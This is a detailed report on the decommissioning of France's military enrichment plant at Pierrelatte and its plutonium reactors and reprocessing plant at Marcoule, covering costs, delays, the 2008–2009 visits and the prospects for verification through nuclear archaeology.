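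The low plant began producing in January 1965, and the very high plant produced its first HEU in April 1967. The French military had asked for at least 600–700 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, enough for 50 or more weapons at 12 kg each. Earlier estimates cited by Philippe and Glaser put the plant's capacity at about 300,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. The SWU is the standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium.

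The civil diffusion plant next door, Georges Besse, had a capacity of 10.8 million separative work units a year. Once it reached full production in 1982, it could supply the military plant with low-enriched uranium (LEU), and COGEMA shut the low plant and most of the middle one. Philippe and Glaser report that 1,328 stages stayed in use, exactly the number in the two upper plants plus a quarter of the middle one, although Behar and colleagues imply that the whole middle plant closed that November. From 1984 the remaining stages ran only from April to October, presumably because electricity was cheaper outside the winter. By the time President Chirac closed the military plant, more than a third of it had stood idle for over 13 years.

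### Getting the uranium out

The operators began by pumping out the uranium hexafluoride gas and filling the machines with nitrogen. Solid uranium compounds still coated the inside of the equipment, because over thirty years the gas had reacted with the metal and with moisture in any air that leaked in. In the upper units these deposits were highly enriched, and if workers had let enough of them collect in one place, a chain reaction could have started.

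In the high and very high plants, the operators rinsed the machines with a chemical that turns solid uranium deposits back into gas, which they then pumped out and recovered. The chemical was chlorine trifluoride, according to Chambon, Bonnetaud and colleagues (2014) in *The D&D program of GB1 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. They had been rinsing the George Besse plant the same way since June 2013, and their tests there removed up to 95% of the trapped uranium. The work was easier at the military plant because most of its stages were aluminium, which had not corroded as the steel at George Besse had. After cleaning, about 3 tonnes of uranium at various enrichments remained in the military plant, and Philippe and Glaser report that it had to go for disposal with the equipment.

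Sources disagree about when the plant closed, probably because its machines kept running for rinsing after enrichment had stopped. The engineers say that the plant shut for good in June 1996, whereas Nuclear Weapon Archive's *French Nuclear Facilities* (2001) has HEU production ending in 1996 but the last two units shutting down in 1998. Removing the gas and rinsing the two upper units, the high and very high plants, took a year and a half, and the whole of this first phase took two years. Rinsing at George Besse required airtight machines and working compressors, and the same was almost certainly true at Pierrelatte. The two upper units would therefore have run from time to time into 1998 without enriching anything, and the operators most likely switched the machines off for good that year.

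### From the cells to the drums

The CEA's military branch and COGEMA signed their first dismantling contract on 26 May 1997. They decided to treat the four units as one project, although two of them had closed long before the others. Studies, trials and approvals then lasted until mid-2002.

The first task in each building was to divide it into a clean zone and a nuclear zone. French rules have no threshold below which material from a nuclear zone counts as ordinary scrap, so everything inside that zone became radioactive waste, including tonnes of very pure aluminium. Under Britain's different rules, British Nuclear Fuels recycled 99% of the 160,000 tonnes of metal and concrete from the dismantled diffusion plant at Capenhurst as clean material, according to Philippe and Glaser.

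Workers then took apart the cells, which were groups of 8 stages in the two lower units and 16 in the two upper ones. They put a bar code on each piece because the parts had to be moved some distance. The buildings stood up to a kilometre apart, and the decontamination workshops were up to 3 km away. COGEMA designed special outer containers for moving the diffusers. Workers cut up and cleaned the compressors, heat exchangers, valves and pipes in two workshops, one for parts from the lower units and one for parts from the upper units. Cleaning reduced the U-235 left in the low plant's compressors from 18 g to 9 g.

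The diffusers held 80% of the deposited uranium and went to a separate workshop that COGEMA had built inside the low plant. Before anyone opened a diffuser, a detector measured its gamma rays to determine how much U-235 it contained. Operators used these measurements and the bar codes to track how much U-235 was at each point in the workshop. Workers removed and crushed the barriers, and sent the empty shells for decontamination.

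Workers mixed the crushed material from all four units before packing it. The national disposal site accepted no more than 0.1 g of U-235 per litre, or 22 g in a standard 220-litre drum, and COGEMA set its own limit at 20 g. A few barriers from the very high plant could reach that limit with the drum half empty, while barriers from the low plant would fill a drum and stay far below it. A computer program calculated the mixture that came closest to 20 g, which kept the number of drums down. Workers then set the mixture in concrete and sealed the drum.

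The engineers expected to fill 5,000 drums in this way. At 20 g each, these would contain at most 100 kg of U-235, four times what the IAEA estimates a first bomb would take. But the U-235 is spread through more than a thousand tonnes of ground-up barrier, and some of it is at low enrichment, so recovering it would be far harder than enriching fresh uranium.

### When a restart became impossible

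Rinsing did not prevent a restart. The operators of the neighbouring George Besse plant regularly rinsed parts of it and kept producing. In 1998 the two upper units at Pierrelatte were, if anything, cleaner than they had been for years, and France could still have fed them with uranium from George Besse.

Taking the cells apart stopped the plant from working, but a bar-coded diffuser in storage could in principle be reinstalled. By the end of 2002, workers had disassembled 30% of the cells but completely dismantled only 10% of the diffusers, so several hundred diffusers were probably in storage.

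Crushing the barriers ended the prospect of a restart. The barriers are the only part of the plant that separates isotopes, and each unit had its own secret type, so France would have had to manufacture millions of new ones. It had done this once before, in 1967 and 1968, when the operators replaced all 5 million barrier tubes in the low plant after two and a half years of use and buried the old ones on the site. Officially they did this to improve efficiency, but Philippe and Glaser calculate that deposits had built up about three hundred times faster than the design allowed for, so something had clearly gone wrong. The compressors and pipework were still intact in 1967, whereas the later dismantling reduced them to scrap.

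Mixing the barriers probably also brought this moment forward. The best mixtures combined material from different units, so the workers had good reason to start on the very high plant early.

### Secrecy and staff

The project's terms required workers to dismantle and decontaminate the equipment without revealing its design, and the barrier workshop had the separate task of scrapping classified parts. The CEA listed what was secret and cleared as few workers as possible, which also saved money on background checks. According to Kanazaki (2009) in *Nuclear weapons can be eliminated*, François Bugaut of the CEA told a Japanese reporter that a leak of the machines' layout could help spread the technology. Bugaut's visitors saw the low plant only after most of the equipment had been removed.

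Many of the people who had run the plant did not want to destroy it. Behar and colleagues write that dismantling is "difficult to accept" for staff who have trained to design, build and operate nuclear plants. Some operators and managers could transfer to George Besse. The dismantling workforce of 250, with 100 people from COGEMA and 150 from subcontractors, included a retained core of fewer than 25 experienced people. Others received special training.

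These transfers were good for the staff, but they also preserved France's practical knowledge of diffusion. People who knew how to run a cascade could keep running one a short distance away until Georges Besse closed in June 2012. Dispersing that knowledge was not an aim of the project, and it would have been an odd one, since the civil plant was then supplying fuel for about a hundred reactors.

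### Later and larger than planned

| | Plan in 2003 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Main dismantling begins | Mid-2002 | 2002 |
| Dismantling ends | End of 2007 | 2010, as expected that April |
| Very-low-activity waste | 14,000 tonnes | 20,000 tonnes |
| Crushed barriers | 5,000 drums | 1,330 tonnes |
| Other low-activity waste | 5,000 drums | |
| Pipes | | 1,200 km |
| Cost | | About €600 million, as of 2009 |

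France gave no reason for the delay of about three years, but the diffusers are the most likely cause. To finish by the end of 2007, the workshop would have had to dismantle about 750 of them a year, or three every working day, while measuring each one and tracking its uranium. The engineers still had to deal with asbestos in some auxiliary buildings and do further checks on the risk of a chain reaction. The 800-tonne press that would flatten the metal waste was not due to start until the end of 2004.

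Very-low-activity waste exceeded the forecast by over 40%, though France may have counted some items that the engineers had left out. The cost is harder to judge because Behar and colleagues published no estimate. Kanazaki gives €600 million for Pierrelatte, about a tenth of the €6 billion that France reported for the whole programme, including Marcoule.

The work reached its main goal. When Kanazaki walked through the low plant in 2009, the 900-metre building was nearly empty apart from stacks of white bags. By early 2014, AREVA had decontaminated and dismantled the military plant, according to Chambon and colleagues.

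### What stands there now

The 2003 plan set a goal of stage 2 on the three-stage scale that the IAEA then used, with some further criteria still to be settled. It included no commitment to remove all four emptied buildings. Stage 2 roughly means that the operators have removed or sealed off the contaminated equipment and may use the site under some supervision, while stage 3 allows any use. Behar and colleagues thought the buildings were structurally sound, but the buildings did not meet newer earthquake standards, which limited their industrial use.

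Some dismantling work continued long after 2010. In December 2022, Éric Zelnio of the nuclear safety authority, ASN, reminded a local working group that secret installations at the site were still being dismantled under a separate defence regulator (Catoen, 2024, *CR GT démantèlement du 16 décembre 2022*). The minutes do not name the installations. ASN's *Le démantèlement des installations nucléaires de base*, a chapter of its annual report for 2023, names the Pierrelatte diffusion plants among old sites whose dismantling will produce a great deal of very-low-activity waste. Most likely, the enrichment machinery had gone by about 2010, and the building shells, auxiliary installations or remaining waste have kept the site on the regulators' lists.

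George Besse is now being dismantled in a similar way. In 2014, AREVA planned to finish rinsing the machines, crush the barriers and flatten the metal, this time with a 2,200-tonne press, and to finish cleaning the buildings in 2035. Nuclear Engineering International's *George Besse I demolition starts* reports that Orano, AREVA's successor, has since begun to demolish the plant's two 123-metre cooling towers. A centrifuge plant on the same site has taken over the enrichment.

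## How much of Marcoule has been dismantled?

Dismantling is much further from completion at Marcoule than at Pierrelatte. France made plutonium for weapons at Marcoule in five reactors and separated it in one reprocessing plant, UP1. All six have closed. The three oldest reactors have lost much of the equipment around their cores, but the cores are almost certainly still in place. Workers are still clearing UP1. France has said little about dismantling the other two reactors, the Célestins.

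The end dates in the table come from 2009 and 2010.

| Installation | Job | Operated | Removed | Still there | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Plutonium, a little electricity | 1956–1968 | Chimney, some equipment | Graphite core | 2035 |
| G2 and G3 | Plutonium and electricity | Late 1950s to 1980 (G2) and 1984 (G3) | Cooling equipment, heat exchangers, control buildings | Graphite cores in their concrete shells | 2035 |
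| Célestin (two reactors) | Tritium and plutonium | Late 1960s to 2009 | No public figures | Probably most of both reactors | None given |
| UP1 | Separating plutonium from used fuel | 1958–1997 | Plutonium residues, at least 2,000 tonnes of equipment | Buildings, support plants, old waste | 2035 or 2040 |

### The three graphite reactors

G1, G2 and G3 used natural uranium fuel inside a large stack of graphite. Graphite slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split U-235 so readily that uranium can sustain a chain reaction without enrichment. This suited France, which had no enrichment plant until the 1960s. G1 was the first French reactor to generate electricity, according to Nuclear Engineering International, although its main purpose was to produce plutonium. It shut down in 1968. G2 stopped in 1980 and G3 in 1984, according to *Implication de la CLI Marcoule-Gard dans les processus de Mise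 à l'Arrêt* (2015), a slide presentation by ANCCLI, the French association of local nuclear information committees. All three had closed at least eleven years before President Chirac announced the end of production.

Engineers toppled G1's chimney, which was 100 metres high and weighed 2,200 tonnes, in July 2003. They sawed through one of its three feet and blew up the other two with dynamite, so that it swung over on a hinge onto a bed of earth. At one of the other reactors, Kanazaki found in 2009 that the cooling equipment and heat exchangers were gone but the reactor itself was intact. A year later, France reported that it had finished the first phase of work on all three reactors and had sent 4,000 tonnes of scrap metal to a disposal site in the Aube, in eastern France. The CEA also demolished the control buildings of G2 and G3 in 2010, according to its safety report for that year, *Transparence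 et sécurité nucléaire*.

The remaining part of G2 is a cylinder 34 metres long and 20 metres across, with 1,200 tonnes of graphite inside three metres of concrete. The CEA published a 2020 photograph of it with a caption describing the dismantling as "irreversible" at that stage. France had planned to start the second phase, on the reactors themselves, in 2020 and expected to finish in 2035.

### Nowhere to put the graphite

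Decades of neutron bombardment have made the graphite radioactive. France classes it as low-activity, long-lived waste, although Kanazaki described it as highly radioactive. Its long life makes disposal difficult. Irradiated graphite contains carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years, and chlorine-36, whose half-life is about 300,000 years. Both dissolve in groundwater as negative ions, which clay does not hold back.

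France plans to bury this waste a few tens of metres down, because a surface site would not isolate it for long enough and a deep repository would probably give it more protection than it needs. A 2006 law set 2013 as the opening date for a site. Andra, the national waste agency, has studied one at Vendeuvre-Soulaines, also in the Aube, where the clay is 60 to 70 metres thick. Water seeps down through the clay into a layer of sand that holds groundwater, and the mobile elements would reach that layer within a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of years. The Commission nationale d'évaluation (2025), an expert panel that reviews French research on radioactive waste, therefore found the site unsuitable for the great majority of graphite. Andra thinks it needs a less permeable layer some 80 to 100 metres thick, and has only begun to define what such a site should look like.

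A year later there was still no disposal site for any low-activity, long-lived waste, and the search for one had made no significant progress, according to the Commission nationale d'évaluation's *Rapport d'évaluation n° 20* (2026). The state electricity company EDF has the same problem with its own graphite reactors. Dismantling each of them means removing twenty times as much material as dismantling a reactor of the type France uses today.

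Dismantling can go ahead without a disposal site because, as the Commission points out, operators can store such waste where they produce it. At Marcoule, however, that would mean cutting open a thick concrete shell, removing the graphite by remote control and building another store for it. Leaving the graphite in place seems sensible, but dismantling then cannot finish until France has a disposal site, and nobody has chosen one. France is already 13 years late with that site, so it seems the cores will not be dismantled by 2035.

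### Why UP1 is harder than Pierrelatte

UP1 reprocessed about 18,600 tonnes of used fuel between 1958 and 1997, at first from the military reactors and later also from gas-cooled power stations. Its operators stripped off the metal casing, dissolved the fuel, extracted the uranium and plutonium, and turned the plutonium into oxide powder. Other workshops concentrated the fission products (the radioactive fragments of split atoms) and sealed them in glass.

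Dismantling Pierrelatte meant repeating the same operations on about 4,000 similar diffusers. People could work beside them because the uranium they contained is only weakly radioactive. UP1 is a chain of different workshops, and dismantling each one is a separate job with its own hazards. Fission products such as caesium give off so much radiation that workers have to use remote-controlled arms and telescopic masts in the worst areas. According to Nuclear Engineering International, waiting for the radiation to fade would save little compared with the cost of looking after the plant in the meantime. COGEMA, which operated both UP1 and Pierrelatte, preferred to start at once, while people who knew the plant still worked there.

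Workers first rinse the pipes and vessels, as they did at Pierrelatte, but with liquids. They start with nitric acid and caustic soda, which the plant used in normal operation, then move to harsher chemicals such as hydrofluoric acid. The rinsing leaves radioactive liquid, and the project had removed 11,000 cubic metres of it by mid-2003. Operators have to evaporate this liquid and seal the residue in glass or bitumen. The plants that treat the waste must therefore keep running while workers dismantle the rest of UP1, and then be dismantled themselves.

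Plutonium is a further problem. By mid-2003, workers had removed 20 kg of it from the closed plant, two and a half times the IAEA's significant quantity. Plutonium is most dangerous when inhaled as dust, so workers need sealed suits and careful checks on the way out. These precautions conflict with those for asbestos, which UP1 also contains, because asbestos workers wash down in their suits before taking them off. CEA's *Prise en compte du risque amiante par le SPR dans les chantiers* explains that wet suits can't be checked properly for plutonium and that the water can carry radioactive particles through disposable overalls. In 2016 Marcoule allowed asbestos work in its controlled areas only where there was no radioactive contamination. A project at the site to protect workers from both hazards won a national safety prize in 2025, according to CEA's *Rapport de transparence et sécurité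 nucléaire 2025*.

Then there is the waste from forty years of operation. In 2003 COGEMA still had the following in temporary storage at Marcoule:

- 60,000 drums of radioactive sludge set in bitumen
- 500 cubic metres of resins, sludge and powdered graphite, kept under water
- 2,900 tonnes of magnesium, graphite and other metal parts from fuel
- 26 tonnes of resins and ash contaminated with plutonium or similar elements

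COGEMA knew much more about some of this waste than the rest, and had to identify the waste before packing it. Workers were due to clear the oldest pits first, by 2007. These pits held 6,000 bitumen drums filled between 1966 and 1978. Some of France's bitumen waste is in the same category as the graphite, so it has no disposal site either.

The progress of UP1's dismantling since then is hard to tell. Workers had removed 2,000 tonnes of equipment by mid-2003. In 2009 they were still removing highly contaminated parts by remote control, and planners expected the last of the process equipment to be out by 2016. The asbestos restrictions of that year make it doubtful that they met this date. In a 2018 presentation on the CEA's priorities, Gorgues ranked the retrieval of old magnesium waste at Marcoule first and plutonium-contaminated waste from UP1 second, so much of the work remained.

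### The Célestin reactors

The two Célestins reactors made tritium for French warheads. Operators placed targets of aluminium and lithium in the reactors, where lithium nuclei absorbed neutrons and split into helium and tritium. A workshop elsewhere on the site extracted the tritium. When the reactors held uranium instead, the neutrons produced plutonium. The Célestins made 700–800 kg of it, equal to about an eighth of the stock France holds today.

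The Célestins reactors stopped in December 2009. In its 2015 slides, ANCCLI described G1, G2 and G3 as "partially dismantled" but gave only the shutdown date and former purpose of the Célestins. Gorgues's priorities for 2018 included their tritium-contaminated heavy water, which slows neutrons as graphite does. Removing it is usually an early step in dismantling such a reactor, so work on the Célestins had probably not got very far.

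### What will it cost, and when will it end?

By 2010 France had spent €2 billion of the €6 billion it expected the whole programme to cost. But Kanazaki's figures from a year earlier total €6.7 billion, including €5.6 billion for UP1.

The figure for UP1 was already in use in 2003, when Nuclear Engineering International gave a breakdown: 53% for closing and dismantling the plant and 47% for old waste. The estimates then look like this:

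| | Cost |
|---|---|
| UP1, closing and dismantling | €3.0 billion |
| UP1, old waste | €2.6 billion |
| G1, G2 and G3 | €0.5 billion |
| Pierrelatte | €0.6 billion |
| Total | €6.7 billion |

Without the old waste, the total would be only €4.1 billion, so France's €6 billion figure must include most of that waste. The remaining gap of €0.7 billion could come from rounding, different price years or some waste that France left out. None of these estimates lists the Célestins separately. Even without its old waste, UP1 costs about five times as much to dismantle as Pierrelatte.

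Only part of this is a cost of disarmament. UP1 also reprocessed fuel from civil power stations, and France would have had to clean up after that even if it had never announced a halt. In 1996 the government had EDF, COGEMA and the CEA set up a joint body, Codem, to pay for and supervise the work.

The end date is just as uncertain. In 2003 COGEMA expected to dismantle the production buildings by 2020 and the support plants afterwards. It expected the whole job to take more than 40 years, which suggests an end date of about 2040. Kanazaki also gave 2040 for UP1, whereas France gave 2035 in its 2010 paper. The nuclear safety authority, ASN, has since found that the timetables operators set for civil plants in the 2000s were far too optimistic, and that the new end dates are much later. There is little reason to think the military plants have done better.

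The most recent official assessment is the Commission's report of June 2026, which covers all the CEA's sites and gives no separate date or cost for UP1. The CEA receives about €780 million a year from the state for dismantling and clean-up. It spends 41% of this on maintaining buildings that have yet to be dismantled, and it has postponed several major projects that were ready to start. French law requires dismantling as soon as possible after closure, and the Commission concludes that the CEA's present funds are too small for it to comply. An increase to €845 million is planned from 2028, but the Commission doubts that it will happen. According to the CEA's *Rapport financier 2025*, the money from its dedicated clean-up funds, civil and military, fell from €850 million in 2024 to €818 million in 2025.

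The CEA does not have enough money for everything, so it deals first with the radioactivity that could most easily escape in an accident. By 2026 it had treated most of what it could remove directly, but that was less than 10% of the radioactivity its closed installations had held in 2017. The rest has to wait for new treatment and storage plants, and the Commission expects no large reduction before 2040. One of these plants, DIADEM, is under construction at Marcoule, and the CEA expects to start using it within about five years. It will store highly radioactive waste from dismantling until a deep repository opens.

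The dismantling of UP1 is therefore very unlikely to finish in 2035, and even 2040 looks optimistic. The regulator has asked the CEA for an updated 15-year strategy by the end of 2026, with a timetable for each installation. It is unclear how much of it will be made public. The old military plants belong to a "secret" part of Marcoule with 18 installations, which has its own annual report. *Déchets nucléaires militaires* (Collin and Bouveret, 2021), a study for two French disarmament groups, criticized Parliament for having produced only one report on military nuclear waste, in 1997.

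After visiting Sellafield in Britain in 2023, the Commission reported that the clean-up there would take about a century and was costing £2.3 billion a year, which it blamed on long neglect. France began its clean-up sooner after closure than Britain did, but its present delays could lead to a similar bill.

### Had France "closed and dismantled" everything?

In a paper in April 2010, France told the other members of the NPT that it was the only state to have "closed and dismantled all of its facilities" for making fissile material for weapons. This was not true of Marcoule. According to the same paper, UP1 needed another 25 years of work, the second phase of work on the reactors would not begin for another ten, and two-thirds of the money was still unspent.

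"Closed" was accurate, but the Célestins had stopped only four months earlier, and France left them off its list. The omission also leaves a gap in its account of production. According to the paper, G1, G2 and G3 made the plutonium until 1984, yet production ended only in 1992. UP1 may have spent some of those eight years reprocessing stored fuel. But the Célestins were running throughout and may well have made some of the last plutonium for French weapons.

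The Célestins made hundreds of kilograms of weapon plutonium before 1992, so the word "all" is not justified. France could answer that by 2010 they counted as tritium reactors, and tritium is not a fissile material. That answer holds only for the moratorium, since nothing suggests that they made plutonium for weapons after 1992.

France has a better defence: the plants it did list had already lost essential equipment. A reactor cannot run at power without heat exchangers, even if all its graphite is still in place. Restarting G2 would require rebuilding everything around a core that is more than sixty years old, and it would probably be better to build a new reactor elsewhere. The argument is convincing for the three graphite reactors. It is less clear for UP1, because some of the process equipment was probably still in place in 2010, although twelve years of rinsing and cutting must have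 left the plant unusable. The argument fails for the Célestins, which had operated until December 2009.

The CEA's 2026 exhibition panel is more carefully worded. It says that dismantling began at UP1 in 1997 but does not claim that the work is finished, and it describes G2's condition as irreversible rather than dismantled. Similar wording in 2010 would have been accurate for the graphite reactors, but it would still have left out the Célestins, which were running elsewhere on the site when France showed its closed plants to diplomats, experts and journalists in 2008 and 2009.

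## What could the visitors of 2008 and 2009 verify?

On 21 March 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy presented a new missile submarine, *Le Terrible*, at Cherbourg. He spent much of his speech defending the nuclear deterrent and turned to disarmament near the end. He announced that France would cut its air-launched force by a third and have fewer than 300 warheads (Sarkozy, 2008, *Speech by Nicolas Sarkozy, President of the French Republic*). The Carnegie Endowment (2008), an American think tank, noted that this was the first official figure in 14 years. Sarkozy also invited international experts to "observe the dismantlement" of Pierrelatte and Marcoule.

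Other accounts soon used a stronger word than "observe". The Arms Control Association's *France Upgrades, Trims Nuclear Arsenal* describes an invitation to "verify" the dismantling. The French foreign ministry stayed closer to the speech in July 2009, when it told a deputy that visitors had been able to *constater* (see for themselves) that France had acted on its decision of 1996 (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 47541*). But the English text of France's *Nuclear disarmament* (2010), a paper for that year's NPT review conference, says visitors "were able to verify" that the dismantling was irreversible. The original was in French, so the word may be a translator's choice, but a guided tour could not have verified that much.

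### The three tours

The French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) organised three visits with the foreign ministry, under the president's office:

- 16 September 2008, for representatives of more than 40 members of the Conference on Disarmament (CD)
- 16 March 2009, for non-governmental experts
- 3 July 2009, for about 20 foreign journalists

The number of experts is uncertain. France's *Letter dated 2009/03/27 from the Deputy Permanent Representative of the French Republic* (2009), which informed the CD of the first two visits, gives "over 20", while *Decommissioning, Dismantling and Disarming* (Volant and Garnier, 2012) gives 30. Volant and Garnier, who were heads of communication at the CEA, describe the preparations as a communications job that included setting the route through the buildings and drafting the messages. Every group saw the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, then the G2 reactor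 and the UP1 reprocessing plant at Marcoule.

BASIC, a think tank that took part in the March visit, reported in its *Getting to Zero Update* (2009) that the group came from Britain, the United States and other European countries. It described the plants as "in the process of dismantlement", which was more accurate than France's term, "dismantled".

The Irish Times' *An Irishwoman's Diary* has the fullest description of the press tour. A military plane flew the journalists from near Paris to Orange. At Pierrelatte they watched through thick glass as a press cut and crushed contaminated machinery. About 75 tonnes of waste left the plant every month. At Marcoule they saw the huge concrete cylinder of G2. An officer on Sarkozy's military staff told them that no nuclear-armed state had made such a gesture before.

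Kanazaki had published her account for a Hiroshima newspaper a week earlier, after a separate visit. When she asked an official why France had stopped production, he answered, "Because we've stockpiled enough, though I can't say how much we have." Her hosts did not allow photographs and kept her away from one reactor at Marcoule. She writes that it was believed to be identical to the one at Dimona that made plutonium for Israel's weapons. Dimona is a heavy-water reactor, so the reactor at Marcoule was probably one of the Célestins, which were still running.

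### What a visitor could see

The evidence was best at G2. When the reactor ran, carbon dioxide carried away 250 megawatts of heat through 1,672 metres of pipe, some of it 1.6 metres wide. Visitors standing in front of the reactor could see for themselves that the pipes were gone, and a reactor cannot run at power without cooling.

The evidence from Pierrelatte was less conclusive. Kanazaki describes only the low plant, which had enriched uranium to 2% and had been idle since 1982. France made its weapon-grade uranium in the very high plant, a separate building, so an empty low plant did not prove that the very high plant was empty too. She also wrote, mistakenly, that the low plant had operated until 1996, and she could not have discovered the error by looking at the empty hall.

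The journalists depended on their hosts for anything they could not see. The Irish Times reported a dismantling cost of €5 billion for both sites, while Kanazaki's figures add up to €6.7 billion. The Irish Times wrote that G2's core was too radioactive to open before 2020, while Kanazaki wrote that the work was waiting for a disposal site. Volant and Garnier give both reasons. The cobalt-60 in the metal parts loses half its radioactivity about every five years, and there was no disposal site for the graphite.

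Visitors could not establish from a tour how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) France had made, where it kept them, or whether it had other plants. France told the 2010 conference that it had no fissile material "in excess of its defence requirements". It published neither the size of its stock nor its requirements, so outsiders could not check the statement.

### How an inspection differs

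In those same months the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Kile (2009), in *Nuclear arms control and non-proliferation*, summarises the director general's November 2008 report to the agency's board. Iran was installing or operating about 6,000 centrifuges, feeding uranium into 2,952 of them in one completed module, and had produced some 630 kg of low-enriched uranium (LEU). The agency also had containment and surveillance measures (in practice mostly seals and cameras) on the material and the machines to detect any move towards weapon-grade uranium.

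| | French tours | IAEA safeguards in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the place | The CEA | The agency, among the plants Iran has declared |
| Who measures | Nobody | Inspectors, who check the operator's accounts |
| How long the check lasts | One day | As long as the agreement is in force |
| Who reports | France, and any visitor who wishes to | The director general, to the board |
| What follows a refusal | Nothing | The agency reports it |

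The BASIC newsletter that describes the French visit also reports that Iran repeatedly kept inspectors out of its IR-40 reactor in January and February 2009. Governments knew this because the IAEA told them. France kept a journalist out of a reactor at Marcoule, which is known only because she mentioned it, but France broke no obligation by doing so.

Safeguards also had limits. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more power to look for undeclared activities, so the agency could say much less about plants that Iran had not declared. Inspectors who count a country's current material also have to find out whether the country once made more than it now shows them.

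### Traces in a reactor

Nuclear archaeology means estimating past production from physical traces in old plants and their waste. Fetter introduced the term in *Nuclear Archaeology* (1993), thinking of North Korea and South Africa, whose declarations other governments doubted. Inspectors would begin with operating records. Laboratories can test the age of the paper and ink, but a genuine record can still be wrong, and people who know a plant well could invent a consistent false history.

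A plant's design gives only an upper limit on how much fissile material it made. A reactor like G2 makes about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. At full power, G2 could therefore have made about 90 kg a year, or 2 tonnes between 1958 and 1980. Its actual output depended on how much of that time it ran.

The graphite in a reactor's core can be used to estimate how much plutonium the reactor made. Neutrons turn traces of calcium and nickel in the graphite into the radioactive isotopes calcium-41 and nickel-59, which decay so slowly that almost all of what the reactor made is still there. The amount at any point is therefore proportional to the number of neutrons that passed through it, and a computer model of the reactor can use measurements from several points to estimate total plutonium production. Carbon-14 is less suitable because neutrons make it from nitrogen as well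 as from the graphite. Just 8 parts per million of nitrogen yield as much carbon-14 as the graphite itself, and the nitrogen level changes while a reactor operates.

Fetter expected the method to be accurate to about 10%. France has a stock of roughly six tonnes, so an error of that size would leave 600 kg in doubt, enough for 150 warheads at 4 kg each. The method could expose a large false declaration but could not rule out a hidden reserve.

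The method also works less well for reactors that made tritium. The trace in the surrounding structure is the same whether the neutrons were making tritium or plutonium, so inspectors could only check that the declared amounts of both were consistent with the total. Fetter had American heavy-water reactors in mind, but the same problem applies to the Célestins.

At G2, all 1,200 tonnes of graphite are still inside the concrete, and metal plugs close the openings. The delays at Marcoule have therefore preserved the evidence by accident. Inspectors could still take samples if France agreed, preferably before the graphite goes for disposal.

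### Traces in an enrichment plant

Uranium enrichment leaves evidence in the depleted uranium it discards, known as tails. A tonne of tails with 0.2% U-235 could come from making 5.5 kg of weapon-grade highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 220 kg of low-enriched uranium (LEU) for reactor fuel. Fetter's method for distinguishing the two uses U-234, which is lighter than U-235 and moves up the enrichment cascade faster. A longer cascade leaves less U-234 in the tails, so the ratio of U-235 to U-234 there is 10–12% higher after HEU production than after LEU production.

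The U-234 content of natural uranium can vary by more than 10% between ores. Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, found that the method works best when inspectors know where the uranium came from. Without that knowledge, they may still be able to tell HEU production from LEU production, but estimating the quantity is harder. Pierrelatte poses a further problem because from 1982 it started with uranium that the civil plant next door had already enriched. Most of the tails from its last 14 years therefore probably lie among the civil plant's much larger stock.

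The uranium particles that had collected on the barrier tubes at Pierrelatte held a more detailed record. According to Philippe and Glaser, the particles' enrichment shows roughly where in the cascade a tube had been, and their age shows when that part of the plant was running. The particles can be dated because they contain almost no thorium when they form from the gas, and their U-234 then decays into thorium-230 at a known rate. Philippe and Glaser calculated that a single tube, out of several million, might be enough to distinguish one production history from another. By dating particles individually to within two or three months, analysts could in principle reconstruct the plant's whole history. Nobody had yet tried this on real barriers, and Philippe and Glaser called for experiments.

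By then France had rinsed, crushed and mixed the barriers, which made Pierrelatte impossible to restart but also destroyed the best evidence of what it had produced. Rinsing removed most of the deposits, but mixing did more damage, because a particle is much less informative when its original position in the plant is unknown.

### Fourteen tonnes or thirty-five?

That evidence would have been useful, because estimates of how much HEU Pierrelatte made differ by a factor of 2.5. The older estimate was 35 tonnes, give or take 5, while Philippe and Glaser estimated 14 tonnes, give or take 2. The 21-tonne difference would be enough for 1,750 weapons at 12 kg each. The current estimate of France's stock, about 25 tonnes, lies between the two.

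An estimate based on the gas flow, the separation factor and the number of stages puts the very high plant's output at about 580 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. According to a 1995 newspaper article, some of the plant's first compressors had run for over 200,000 hours. Adding the final season gives about 23.4 years of operation, or 13.6 tonnes at that rate.

The yearly figure is uncertain, though, because sources disagree on the number of stages. Philippe and Glaser took 1,150 from the same newspaper article, whereas the engineers who dismantled the plant give 912. With 912 stages and nothing else changed, their equation yields about 160 kg a year, roughly a quarter of what the military had asked for. Either the barriers in that unit worked better than the plant's average, or more gas flowed through it than published sources suggest. An inspector could have counted the stages and tested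 a barrier while the plant was intact, but the visitors of 2008 and 2009 came too late to do either.

Some evidence may survive. France could publish COGEMA's U-235 measurements and bar-code records for the diffusers, if it has kept them, but the operator made these itself, after the rinsing. Philippe and Glaser suggest using the compressors instead of the barriers, because each compressor from the low plant still held about 900 g of a uranium compound after cleaning. The operators buried the first set of low-plant barriers on the site in the late 1960s, but these would cover only two and a half years of low enrichment.

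France kept some diffuser tubes for display. In April 2011 the CEA opened a permanent exhibition inside G2, on the platform in front of the reactor, where guided groups of up to 30 people can see models, posters and parts from Pierrelatte. Volant and Garnier mention that the parts are spares the plant never used. They are therefore safe to display and carry no trace of production.

France could have demolished the plant and still preserved evidence. Philippe and Glaser asked states to keep some contaminated barriers intact, or at least to analyse them carefully before disposal. Keeping a few hundred tubes in a sealed store would not have helped France restart a plant that needed millions. Secrecy is a more serious objection, because the barriers were the most closely guarded part of the plant and an analyst would have to handle them. France could have met this objection by letting inspectors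 sample the deposits without seeing the tubes, or by sealing the tubes until both sides had agreed on a method.

### How other states responded

The first reactions were cool. When the French ambassador presented Sarkozy's speech to the Conference on Disarmament (CD) on 27 March 2008, Iran's representative accused nuclear-weapon states, including France, of "fabricating every excuse" to avoid disarmament. Reaching Critical Will (2008), a disarmament group that follows the CD, welcomed France's openness but pointed out that the country was modernising every branch of its nuclear forces.

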